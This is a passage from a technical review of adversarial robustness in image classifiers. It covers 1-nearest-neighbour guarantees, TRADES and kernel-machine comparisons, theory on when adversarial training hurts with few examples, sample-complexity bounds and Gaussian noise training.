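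The largest gain came on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues had trained their network for an L∞ budget of 0.3, and the two methods did equally well up to that level. At 0.4, Voronoi training kept 76.3% accuracy, while the older network kept 2.6%. Part of this gap arose because the older network had been trained only up to 0.3. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell retrained it at 0.4, its average accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.76, compared with 0.81 for Voronoi training.

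On CIFAR-10, both methods averaged 0.29. Voronoi training did better against large changes and worse on clean images. One possible reason is that the nearest image of another class is often far away in pixel space, so a Voronoi cell can include changes much larger than the usual budget.

These scores all come from the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, so they are only upper bounds on robustness. In the 2018 paper, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues without using gradients. They moved each test image towards every other test image as far as the budget allowed and checked the predicted label. This crude search reduced accuracy to 90.6%, compared with 88.8% for the best white-box attack at the time. They also argued that the network showed one of the warning signs of gradient masking, so an evaluation of its successor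 should have included attacks without gradients.

### A guarantee for 1-NN

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, argue for 1-NN without assuming anything about surfaces. Their guarantee applies to each input separately. Let a be the distance from an input to the nearest stored point with the correct label, and b the distance to the nearest one with a wrong label. If b is greater than a + δ, no change to the input with L2 norm below δ/2 can alter the prediction.

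The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Moving the input by a vector v changes its distance from any stored point by at most ‖v‖. After the move, the nearest correct point is at most a + ‖v‖ away, and every wrong point is at least b − ‖v‖ away. The difference between these distances is at least

$$(b - \|v\|) - (a + \|v\|) = b - a - 2\|v\| > \delta - 2\|v\|$$

which is positive if ‖v‖ is less than δ/2. So the nearest stored point still has the correct label.

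Suppose the nearest stored point with the correct label is at distance a = 5 from the input, and the nearest with a wrong label is at distance b = 6. The guarantee then covers any change shorter than 0.5. Considering only these two points, the true distance to the boundary is (b² − a²) divided by twice the distance between them. This equals 0.5 only if the input lies on the straight line between the two points. If the lines from the input to the two points meet at a right angle, the true distance is 0.70.

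A training image is at distance zero from itself, so 1-NN still classifies it correctly after any change smaller than half the distance to the nearest training image of another class. Adversarially trained networks often misclassify perturbed versions of their own training images. 1-NN gives new images the same protection only in the limit of unlimited data, when each has a training image of its own class arbitrarily close to it.

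The guarantee for 1-NN requires that the classes not overlap. Wang and colleagues proved that 1-NN becomes fragile where classes overlap as the data grow. Hagai and Weiss consider separation a reasonable assumption for images, because researchers choose attack budgets small enough to leave the true label unchanged. The guarantee is much weaker for L∞ attacks. A change of 8/255 in every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of 1.74, so guaranteed protection on the training set requires the classes to be about 3.5 apart in L2 distance.

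### 1-NN against TRADES

Hagai and Weiss compared 1-NN with TRADES, an adversarial training method from 2019. TRADES penalises errors on the original image and differences between the network's outputs for the original and attacked images. They ran both methods on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, such as dogs and frogs, and did the same for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

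The L∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for the other two. The L2 budget was the L2 length of a change that moves every coordinate by the full L∞ budget, which is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 8.4 for the others. The TRADES networks were trained only against the L∞ attack. For "tuned" TRADES, Hagai and Weiss tried up to 600 settings per pair and kept the one with the highest accuracy under the L∞ attack. The table gives average accuracy over the 45 pairs, in per cent.

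| Data and attack | 1-NN | TRADES, tuned | TRADES, standard settings | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 75.1 | 92.7 | 95.2 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 58.8 | 73.4 | 58.5 | 32.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 53.0 | 27.9 | 14.1 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, clean | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 79.4 | 97.1 | 89.0 | 3.3 |
| MNIST, L2 | 85.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean | 97.4 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 98.8 |
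| Fashion-MNIST, L∞ | 72.7 | 79.1 | 64.6 | 5.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, L2 | 71.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

Tuned TRADES was more robust than 1-NN to the attack it trained on, but 1-NN was far more robust to the L2 attack. 1-NN was also much faster to prepare, taking a third of a second on one CIFAR-10 pair, while TRADES took about two hours to train.

Hagai and Weiss then tested 69 ten-class CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models. All had been trained against L∞ attacks, one of them with 50 million additional generated images. Under the L2 attack, 1-NN beat almost all of them. One of the networks failed on more than 95% of images.

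They conclude that adversarial training mostly protects against the kind of change used in training, while 1-NN resists any small change. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the table suggests.

They describe the L2 changes as only slightly different from the L∞ ones, but the L2 attacker is much stronger. Every change with an L∞ size of 8/255 or less has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so the L2 attacker can use all of them and many more. It can also concentrate the change on the pixels where it does most harm, instead of having to spread it out as the L∞ attacker does. RobustBench uses an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, less than a third of 1.74.

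A network can have excellent L∞ robustness and be weak in L2 even when training succeeds. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove this for two concentric spheres. In their construction, with radii of 1 and 3 in 1,000 dimensions, the best boundary against L2 attacks is an L2 distance of 1 from the inner sphere, while the best boundary against L∞ attacks comes within 0.09 of it.

But the mismatch between training and test attacks can't be the whole explanation. Hagai and Weiss also ran a version of TRADES that trained on L2 and L∞ attacks together. Its L2 accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28.6%, less than one percentage point above tuned TRADES. On MNIST, its L∞ accuracy fell to 5.8%. These L2 budgets may be too large for the method.

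On a two-class problem, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust accuracy of 50% at every attack budget. On CIFAR-10, 1-NN beat this constant classifier by only three percentage points under the L2 attack and nine under the L∞ attack. TRADES did worse than the constant classifier under the L2 attack, so the comparison with TRADES makes 1-NN's result look much better than it is.

The networks' scores raise a separate doubt. Hagai and Weiss note that ordinary training usually leaves almost no robustness, but their ordinarily trained networks scored 32.5% under the L∞ attack on CIFAR-10. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) reports 4.9% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the same type of network. Two-class problems are easier to defend because the attacker has only one wrong label to aim for.

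The ordinary networks were also unusually poor on clean images, scoring 86.0% compared with 92.7% for tuned TRADES. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, so the ordinary networks may have been badly trained. The attack may also have been too weak, since Hagai and Weiss relied mainly on one gradient method. A stronger attack would lower the networks' scores, so it could narrow TRADES's lead under L∞ but not 1-NN's lead under L2.

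For 1-NN, an exact attack like that of Yang and colleagues avoids this doubt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) shows that such an attack can be computed in polynomial time, and Hagai and Weiss state that they calculated 1-NN's robust accuracy exactly.

Yet their MNIST figures can't both be exact for the same attack rules and test images. Every change allowed in the L∞ attack is also allowed in the L2 attack, so 1-NN should score no higher under L2, but it scored 85.4% under L2 and 79.4% under L∞. The L2 score is implausible in any case. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so two random images are typically no more than about 12 apart. A change of 8.4 can therefore move an image most of the way to an image of another digit. Past the halfway point, the changed image is closer to that other image than to the original, so 1-NN should fail on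 most images.

Even the CIFAR-10 result looks high. Suppose the nearest photograph with the correct label is 8 away from the input, and the nearest with a wrong label lies in a direction at right angles to it. The second photograph must then be at least 10.5 away for the prediction to withstand a change of 1.74. That is a wide margin for a rule that mislabels a quarter of clean images, and 53% of test images would need a similar margin. An independent calculation with an exact method would settle the matter. Until then, the experiments are better evidence that these networks are weak against large L2 changes than that 1-NN is strong.

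Hagai and Weiss don't recommend 1-NN on raw pixels for practical use, because its clean accuracy is too low. They suggest applying it to features that another model computes from the image. That could raise accuracy, but the guarantee would cover changes to the features rather than the pixels. If a small change to the pixels can change the features ten times as much, the guaranteed pixel distance is a tenth of the feature distance.

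### Kernel machines against networks

Kernel machines also classify an input by its distance from stored training points, but they are more accurate than 1-NN on many problems. For each class, a kernel machine computes the score

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$$

where the xᵢ are the training points, K falls with distance and training sets the weights αᵢ. The Gaussian kernel falls with the square of the distance, and the Laplacian kernel with the distance itself. Both have a length scale that determines how quickly they fall. With squared loss and a length scale close to zero, the nearest stored point dominates the sum and the classifier behaves like 1-NN.

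In November 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* compared these models with networks on ten-class problems, mainly Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (handwritten digits). The networks included a fully connected network, LeNet (a small convolutional network) and the much larger WideResNet. The table gives the percentage accuracy of models without adversarial training, under PGD attacks with L∞ budgets of 8/255 and 20/255.

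| Model | Fashion-MNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian kernel, logistic loss | 88.2 | 73.0 | 48.2 | 92.3 | 85.1 | 62.6 |
| Laplacian kernel, squared loss | 90.3 | 66.3 | 30.4 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 69.5 |
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 |
| WideResNet | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 30.7 |

On Fashion-MNIST the kernel models were far more robust, but their clean accuracy was a few points lower. On KMNIST, WideResNet was the most robust of the four models at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and the least robust at 20/255.

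Some kernel models also matched or beat adversarially trained networks. Under L2 attacks, a Laplacian kernel model with squared loss did about as well as networks trained against L2 attacks with a budget of 1. The most striking result was on KMNIST, where a Gaussian kernel model with logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy against attacks with a budget of 40/255, while the adversarially trained LeNet kept 28.0% and the fully connected network 20.1%. Those two networks had been trained against much weaker attacks, with a budget of 16/255.

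The kernel alone can't explain that result, because a model with the same Gaussian kernel but squared loss kept only 12.5%. The training loss, or how the attack interacts with it, evidently matters a great deal.

To check for gradient masking, the researchers used a black-box attack that estimates gradients from changes in the model's output. It was weaker than PGD on the kernel machines, as expected if PGD's gradients are informative. It was stronger only on classifiers that approximate the Laplacian kernel with random features, so the white-box attacks had overstated the robustness of those classifiers. The check is reassuring but not conclusive, and the researchers acknowledge that attacks designed for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. The study did not include an exact calculation like the one for 1-NN.

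Adversarial training made kernel machines even more robust. The method adds a penalty on how steeply the scores change near the training points. Training one model on ten classes took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for a plain kernel machine and 15 minutes for an adversarially trained fully connected network. On Fashion-MNIST, the resulting model had the lowest clean accuracy of the models tested.

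Kernel machines had a much smaller advantage on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where the tests covered only five pairs of classes. They beat the fully connected network on four of the five pairs, by up to four percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines under L2 attacks and more robust under L∞ attacks.

On SVHN, a data set of photographed house numbers, a plain Gaussian kernel model had a clean accuracy of 62.6%. A variant that learns which combinations of pixels matter most, and measures distance mainly along those, reached 82.5%. But under adversarial perturbations of size 8/255, the variant's accuracy fell to 21.3%, compared with 34.4% for the plain model. On other data sets too, more rounds of this feature learning tended to reduce robustness.

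## Adversarial training with few examples

Adversarial training normally lowers robust error but reduces clean accuracy to some extent. When training examples are few, it can raise robust error as well as reduce clean accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, proved this for linear classifiers and found the same effect in image networks, even though they trained and tested against the same kind of attack.

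### Attacks that remove class information

Most research on adversarial training concerns changes too small to see. Clarysse and colleagues study visible ones, such as a sticker on a stop sign, motion blur on a flying bird, or a deep shadow. A person can still name the object, but the image contains less evidence of what it is. Clarysse and colleagues call these directed attacks, because the attacker uses the allowed change to hide the class. An L∞ attack instead exploits whatever the particular network relies on, and may barely affect the object itself.

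In the 2022 paper, an attack is directed if, for any model with low clean error, the worst perturbation is close to the one that would be worst for the true labelling rule. The version that Clarysse and colleagues published in 2023 defines directed attacks more loosely, as perceptible attacks that reduce useful class information for any model.

The attacks must also be consistent, meaning that they never change the true class. A classifier that follows the true rule therefore has no robust error. With unlimited data, a learner could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, so any harm must come from having too few examples.

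### A linear classifier with fewer examples than coordinates

In the theorem, each input has d coordinates. The first is r/2 for the positive class and −r/2 for the negative class. The other d − 1 are standard normal noise, independent of the class. The attacker can shift the first coordinate by up to ε, which is less than r/2. The number of training examples, n, is less than d − 1.

The learner uses the maximum-margin rule. Among all weight vectors of length 1, this is the one that makes the lowest score on the training set as high as possible, where scores count as positive if they point to the correct label. Logistic regression approaches the same rule on such data if training goes on long enough. (Clarysse and colleagues ran up to ten million passes over the data in their simulations, because convergence is so slow.)

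In Clarysse and colleagues' example, d = 1,000, n = 50 and r = 12. The first coordinate separates the classes with a margin of 6, but the noise coordinates can also separate the 50 training examples by chance. The noise part of each example has a length of about √999, or 31.6, and the 50 noise vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Reversing the vectors from the negative class, adding all 50 together and rescaling the sum to length 1 gives a direction that separates the training examples with a margin of about 31.6/√50 = 4.47. This direction doesn't help classify new inputs. Clarysse and colleagues prove that, with 95% probability, the largest margin achievable with the noise coordinates alone, γ, is within about 1.4 of 4.47.

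The maximum-margin rule weights each of the two directions in proportion to its margin, so the weights on the informative coordinate and the accidental direction are in the ratio 6 to 4.47.

Now add adversarial training with a budget of 4. The attack moves the first coordinate of every training example from 6 to 2, or from −6 to −2. Training on attacked points is therefore the same as ordinary training on data shifted towards the boundary. The accidental direction still has a margin of 4.47, so the proportions are now 2 to 4.47. In general, if θ̃ is the accidental direction and ε_tr the training budget, the weights are

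$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(r-2\varepsilon_{tr})^2 + 4\gamma^2}}\left(r - 2\varepsilon_{tr},\ 2\gamma\,\tilde\theta\right)$$

A new input has fresh noise, so its score along θ̃ is a standard normal draw instead of a reliable 4.47. If the attacker's budget at test time is ε_te, the robust error is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{tr})(r/2-\varepsilon_{te})}{\gamma}\right)$$

The table applies these formulas with γ = 4.47 and a test budget of 4. The figures are original calculations.

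| Training budget | Weight on the informative coordinate | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | under 0.001% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.75 | under 0.001% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | under 0.001% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.003% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.4% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 9.0% | 32.7% |

Training against the exact attack used at test time increases the robust error by a factor of about 50. The attack makes the one real feature look weaker than it is but leaves the accidental patterns unchanged, so the learner relies more on those patterns.

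Under the theorem, robust error rises with every increase in the training budget, whatever the test budget, as long as both stay below r/2. The theorem also gives a lower bound on this harm, and the simulation results were close to that bound.

The harm is greatest at an intermediate amount of data. With both budgets at 4, the formula gives a maximum gap of 24 percentage points between the two methods, at about 58 coordinates per example. With fewer examples, the ordinary classifier also starts to rely on chance patterns in the training data, and the gap narrows.

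The result extends to small L1 attacks, where the absolute changes to the coordinates add up to at most ε. The best L1 attack applies the full change of ε to the coordinate with the largest weight, which here is the informative one.

### Other perturbations on the same data

By contrast, L2 adversarial training gives the same classifier as ordinary training if its budget is below the largest margin, about 7.5. The weight vector has length 1, so an L2 attack of size ε lowers every training score by the same amount and doesn't change which rule has the largest margin. The classifier's robust error against the directed attack is 0.4%.

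Gaussian noise can do either. These are original calculations for squared loss with unlimited noisy copies of the 50 examples. Noise added equally to all coordinates acts as a ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights but hardly changes their proportions, so the robust error stays near 0.4%. If the trainer instead adds noise only to the informative coordinate, to match the attack, the learner can bring its loss to zero by giving that coordinate no weight, because the noise coordinates can fit all 50 labels exactly. Any amount of noise on the informative coordinate has this effect if training continues to the minimum, and the resulting classifier does no better than chance.

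Matching the training perturbation to the attack is thus the worst of these choices. It would do no harm with unlimited data, because the accidental patterns would disappear, whereas noise in the earlier two-feature example could do harm even then.

### Clean error and susceptibility

Clarysse and colleagues explain the effect by splitting robust error into two parts. The first is clean error. The second is susceptibility, which is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes under attack. An attacked input can be wrong only if the classifier was wrong to begin with or the attack changed its answer, so

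$$\text{robust error} \le \text{clean error} + \text{susceptibility}$$

The two sides can differ because an input counts twice if the classifier gets it wrong and the attack would also change the label. In the linear setting, the published version adds that robust error is at least the clean error plus half the susceptibility.

Adversarial training is supposed to reduce susceptibility. A classifier that ignored the informative coordinate would have zero susceptibility, since the attack could not change its answer, but it would be wrong half the time. Clarysse and colleagues argue that adversarial training moves the classifier towards ignoring that coordinate, and that this increases clean error more than it reduces susceptibility.

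One of their examples fits this description, with a weaker signal (r = 6) and a test budget of 2.5. By the formulas above, training with the same budget reduces susceptibility from 37% to 21%, but raises clean error from 2% to 37% and robust error from 37% to 48%.

In the example with r = 12, however, the formulas imply that clean error and susceptibility both rise, with susceptibility going from 0.4% to 18.5% at a training budget of 4. The ordinary classifier's boundary is typically about 6 away from an input along the informative coordinate, with a spread of 0.75, so a shift of 4 rarely reaches it. Adversarial training widens the spread to 2.2, so the same shift crosses the boundary for many more inputs. Susceptibility falls only once the spread is so wide that many inputs lie more than 4 from the boundary on either side. The harm therefore doesn't depend on a trade-off between clean error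 and susceptibility, since both can get worse when the signal is strong.

### Birds in shadow and masked photographs

The theorem covers one kind of data and one kind of classifier, so Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same pattern in neural networks. For their Waterbirds data set, they pasted birds cut from photographs onto random backgrounds of forest, bamboo, ocean or lake. The task is to tell water birds from land birds. The network was a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

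In the illumination attack, the attacker brightens or darkens the bird by up to 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and leaves the background unchanged. Each image was tested at 65 levels of lighting and counted as an error if any of them fooled the network. This search does not use gradients, so gradient masking is not a concern.

Adversarial training raised the robust error when there were fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it when there were more. With 20 images, the susceptibility fell slightly, but the clean error rose by much more. Stopping both kinds of training at the point of lowest robust error on held-out images reduced the gap, but the robust error was still higher with adversarial training (33.5%) than without it (29.1%).

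The published version adds that ordinary training had a clean error below 10% even at the smallest sample size, so the effect isn't confined to networks that have barely learned the task. For motion blur, adversarial training began to help with fewer images. It did slight harm with 20 images and helped with 50.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker places a 2 × 2 black square anywhere on the image. The evaluation covered every position. Trying them all during training would take too long, so the trainer used gradients to pick four promising positions and then took the one that was worst for the network. The table gives results for networks trained on 500 images, 50 from each class. All figures are percentages, and "adv." means adversarial training.

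| Network | Clean error, ordinary | Clean error, adv. | Susceptibility, ordinary | Susceptibility, adv. | Robust error, ordinary | Robust error, adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44 | 52 | 50 | 40 | 64 | 66 |
| ResNet50 | 45 | 53 | 47 | 45 | 62 | 68 |
| VGG11 | 40 | 48 | 43 | 34 | 55 | 63 |
| VGG16 | 41 | 50 | 48 | 42 | 60 | 65 |

These results match the split that Clarysse and colleagues describe. Adversarial training made all four networks less susceptible, but it raised their clean error by eight or nine points and their robust error by two to eight. With larger training sets, adversarial training gave the lower robust error.

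Clarysse and colleagues tuned each method for low robust error on held-out images, and the ordinary networks ended up with at least 100 times as much weight decay, which penalises large weights. This difference may explain some of the gap in the table.

Another experiment varied only the strength of the training attack. With 500 images, a stronger attack, which searched more candidate positions for the mask, reduced the network's susceptibility but raised its clean error by more, so the robust error went up. This contradicts the usual advice to train against the strongest attack available.

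The clearest evidence for the mechanism comes from a small experiment on hand gestures, with 300 infrared training images and a linear classifier whose weights can be displayed as a picture. Training with larger masks raised the robust error, and the weights showed more reliance on patches of background. This matches the theorem's prediction that the classifier memorises the background when attacks hide the hand.

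### Harm to clean accuracy alone

In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) asked why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, and another is that the network is too small to represent such a classifier. They point out that ordinary and adversarial training both reach 100% accuracy on the training images, and that the adversarially trained network also classifies all the attacked training images correctly. The network can therefore fit the training data robustly, but it generalizes poorly, misclassifying more than half of the attacked test images.

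To show that this can happen even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict, they constructed a regression problem in which the true function is a staircase. Most inputs are whole numbers, each labeled with its own value plus some noise. A few inputs lie slightly to either side of a whole number and have the same correct output as that number. Because the staircase is flat around every whole number, it is both accurate and robust.

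Ordinary training on a few points finds a straight line, which is right at nearly every input because nearly all inputs are whole numbers. Adversarial training requires the curve to be flat around each training point, so it has to bend between them. If the training set contains 2 and 5 but neither 3 nor 4, a straight line still gives 3 at 3. A smooth cubic curve that is flat at 2 and at 5 gives about 2.8. (That figure is an illustration, not a result from the paper.)

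With 40 training points, the robust curve did worse than the ordinary one on new inputs. With 25,000, the training set covered every whole number, and the robust curve did better because it also got the rare inputs between the steps right. The loss function is convex, so the robust curve's worse result with 40 points can't be explained by training failing to find the best fit.

Raghunathan and colleagues also tried random perturbations in place of worst-case ones. They sampled points near each training input, gave them that input's label and added them to the training set, which amounts to noise injection. With few examples, this raised the clean error much as worst-case perturbations did. Worst-case perturbations raise the error because they require the model to learn a complicated shape from too little data, and random perturbations require something similar.

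If the true function is flat everywhere, the robust solution is also the simple one. In that version of the problem, adversarial training had lower clean error at every sample size, because it averaged out some of the noise in the outputs.

Both patterns appear in real data. On subsets of CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew. On MNIST, adversarial training gave lower clean error than ordinary training, with the largest benefit on small training sets, and both methods reached the same low error with enough data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) also found a benefit on MNIST when data were scarce, but found that robust models had lower clean accuracy when data were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a different weight initialization, which made their training more successful.

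Unlabelled data can replace some labelled data. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels extra inputs, and adversarial training then uses them along with the original examples. In the staircase problem, 1,000 unlabelled points removed most of the disadvantage. This works because the ordinary model is already accurate at whole numbers and so labels them well. The ordinary classifier is also accurate in Clarysse and colleagues' setting, but they suspect, without having tested it, that standard remedies like this one may not work against directed attacks, because those attacks weaken every relevant feature.

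More data doesn't always remove the extra clean error caused by adversarial training. Kumano proves that, for two Gaussian classes and L2 attacks, the adversarially trained transformer has a fixed amount of excess clean error even with unlimited data whenever the informative directions differ in variance. In that case the most accurate rule differs from the most robust one, whereas in the staircase problem they are the same.

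### When the attack removes the unreliable features

The standard argument for adversarial training is that it stops a network from relying on fragile features. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove a version of this for data made of patches, loosely modelled on photographs. Each class has a robust feature that is strong but appears in only a few patches, like a cat's ears, and a non-robust feature that is weak but appears in most patches, like the texture of its fur.

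The learner is a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters to every patch. Early in training, the weight on a feature grows at a rate that depends on the cube of the feature's strength, summed over the patches that contain it. In Li and Li's simulation, one patch has the robust feature at strength 2, and 15 patches have the non-robust feature at strength 1. The sum is 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust feature, so ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust one.

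This gives high clean accuracy but no protection. The attacker's L∞ budget in the simulation is 1.2, which is enough to replace the weak feature in every patch with the other class's weak feature, but only enough to lower the strong feature from 2 to 0.8.

Adversarial training starts the same way. But as the network comes to rely on the weak feature, the attack begins to cancel that feature, and the network stops learning from it. The strong feature survives the attack, so its weight keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until this switch, which came after about 150 rounds of training. Li and Li prove that as the patch dimension grows, robust error tends to one under ordinary training and to zero under adversarial training.

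Li and Li's result differs from Clarysse and colleagues' linear theorem more in which feature the attack damages than in the number of training examples. Li and Li's attacker can erase the weak feature, but the network can still learn a reliable one. In the linear theorem, the attacker weakens the only reliable feature, and all that remains is noise. Li and Li's proof does assume a training set whose size is polynomial in the patch dimension, but the simulation used 100 examples with 1,600 coordinates each, a ratio close to that in the linear example.

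Li and Li also report that networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN mostly learn non-robust features under ordinary training and robust ones under adversarial training. This evidence is weaker than the proof because of how they obtained images containing only "robust" features. They reconstructed the images from the internal activations of an adversarially trained network, which is partly why a second adversarially trained network recognises them.

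Real data probably contain both kinds of feature. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio et al., 2024) analyses linear classifiers on mixtures of them. It defines the usefulness of each group of features as the group's correlation with the label, and its robustness as how much of that correlation survives the worst attack. The paper's formulas give the exact clean and robust errors when the numbers of examples and coordinates are both large and in a fixed ratio.

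If all the features are of one kind, every form of adversarial training performs equally well once data are plentiful. If there are several kinds, training can protect some directions without reducing accuracy, but protecting others reduces it. They also find that protecting all directions equally is an effective defence, even though the trainer could concentrate on some. This agrees with the L2 calculation above, where spreading the training budget over all directions at least did no harm.

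### How much data robustness needs

Adversarial training is only one way to learn a robust classifier, so its failures with few examples could come from the method or from the shortage of data. Prach and Lampert (2024) argue in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the shortage of data is the more fundamental problem.

They prove that for any training-set size, there are problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but no method can learn a robust one. In their construction, all but one of the coordinates are +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign always equals the label.

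A learner that reads the last coordinate is always right on clean inputs, but the attacker can set that coordinate to zero. The learner must then know the arbitrary rule, which it can learn only for the combinations in the training set. For 50,000 examples, the construction uses 22 coordinates of the first kind, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Any method can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is below 51%. The theorem applies to every learning method, including noise injection, whereas the geometric argument of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell is specifically about the inefficiency of adversarial training.

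Prach and Lampert also prove that an amount of data exponential in d, the number of input coordinates, is enough. If every coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and some classifier withstands L∞ attacks of size δ, then 1-NN with 37 × (1/δ)^d training examples (rounding 1/δ up to a whole number) reaches 99% average robust accuracy against attacks of size δ/2. For d = 5 and δ = 0.1, that is 3.7 million examples.

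Photographs are not much like an arbitrary rule over millions of combinations, so they looked for similar features in CIFAR-10 using principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 directions with the most variation left only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. A robust classifier can't use such faint signals. The 16 strongest directions, which hold 72% of the variance, gave only 43% test accuracy. With images containing just those 16 directions and the faint ones, clean accuracy was 86% but robust accuracy was 35%.

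They then measured the effect of dataset size directly. Their robust networks were 1-Lipschitz, meaning the output never changes by more than the input does. This let them guarantee a minimum robust accuracy without running an attack. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller subsets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points to the guaranteed accuracy for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 36/255, or 0.14. More computation on the same data helped much less.

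The networks were large enough for the task. One classified nearly every training image correctly even under L2 perturbations of size 1, but did far worse on test images. The same architecture reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss function and 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy with another. If each doubling of the data kept adding five points, raising that 61.7% to 90% would take about 50 times as much data, and probably more, since the gains on MNIST flattened as accuracy approached 100%. These networks didn't use adversarial training, so the figures reflect how hard robust learning is in general and don't show where adversarial training starts to help.

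Two theoretical results seem to contradict this. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) consider learning with a fixed class of rules. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, if some rule in the class makes no errors, the number of examples needed in the worst case is proportional to the VC dimension. Both papers prove that robust learning needs at most a constant multiple of that number, whatever perturbations the attacker is allowed to use. Hanneke and Shaeiri extend the result to cases where no rule in the class is perfect.

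These results are consistent because they compare the hardest problems for each kind of learning, and a particular problem can still be easy for ordinary learning and hard for robust learning. In Prach and Lampert's construction, the tiny coordinate makes the clean task trivial. Without that coordinate, the learner has to choose among all possible labellings of the combinations. That class has a VC dimension as large as the number of combinations, so the new bounds also require millions of examples.

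The guarantees also don't apply to adversarial training as people usually do it. An idealised version picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on attacked training data. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro had already proved in 2019 that this can fail however many examples there are, even when the class has a VC dimension of 1. Each such rule may have a weak spot near most inputs, and a single weak spot near an input is enough for an attack to succeed.

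The new methods train many rules on random parts of the data and take a majority vote. An attacker must find one perturbation that fools at least half of the rules, which is much harder if the rules are vulnerable to different perturbations. Montasser shows that the number of rules needed can be exponential in the VC dimension for some classes, but is only proportional to it for linear classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest developing practical forms of adversarial training from this idea.

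Voting would not necessarily fix the linear classifier trained on 50 examples. Linear rules through the origin in 1,000 dimensions have a VC dimension of 1,000, so the guarantee is informative only with several thousand examples, far beyond the range where Clarysse and colleagues' theorem holds.

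## Gaussian noise added to neural-network training data

Training on noisy images takes little more computation than ordinary training, because the trainer doesn't have to compute any attacks. The networks in this section receive noise only during training; adding noise at prediction time is a separate defence. Training noise acts as a ridge penalty on the weights of a linear classifier, and roughly as a penalty on the curvature of a network's loss.

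### The penalty that noise adds

If the noise vector η is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the loss at the noisy input as

$$L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \eta\cdot\nabla L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^{\top} H \eta$$

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives for every pair of input coordinates. Gaussian noise has mean zero, so the gradient term vanishes when we average over the noise. Its coordinates are independent, so the off-diagonal entries of H vanish too, and each diagonal entry is multiplied by the variance σ²:

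$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\left[L(x+\eta)\right] \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

The trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. Training on Gaussian noise therefore favours networks whose loss has low curvature, summed over all directions, around each training image.

Salt-and-pepper noise works differently. With probability p, it replaces each pixel by pure black (0) or pure white (1), each equally likely. A pixel with value xᵢ then changes by p(½ − xᵢ) on average, which isn't zero unless the pixel is mid-grey. Wiemann and colleagues show that the average loss becomes

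$$L(x) + p\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-x_i\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} + \frac{p}{2}\sum_i\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-x_i+x_i^2\right)H_{ii}$$

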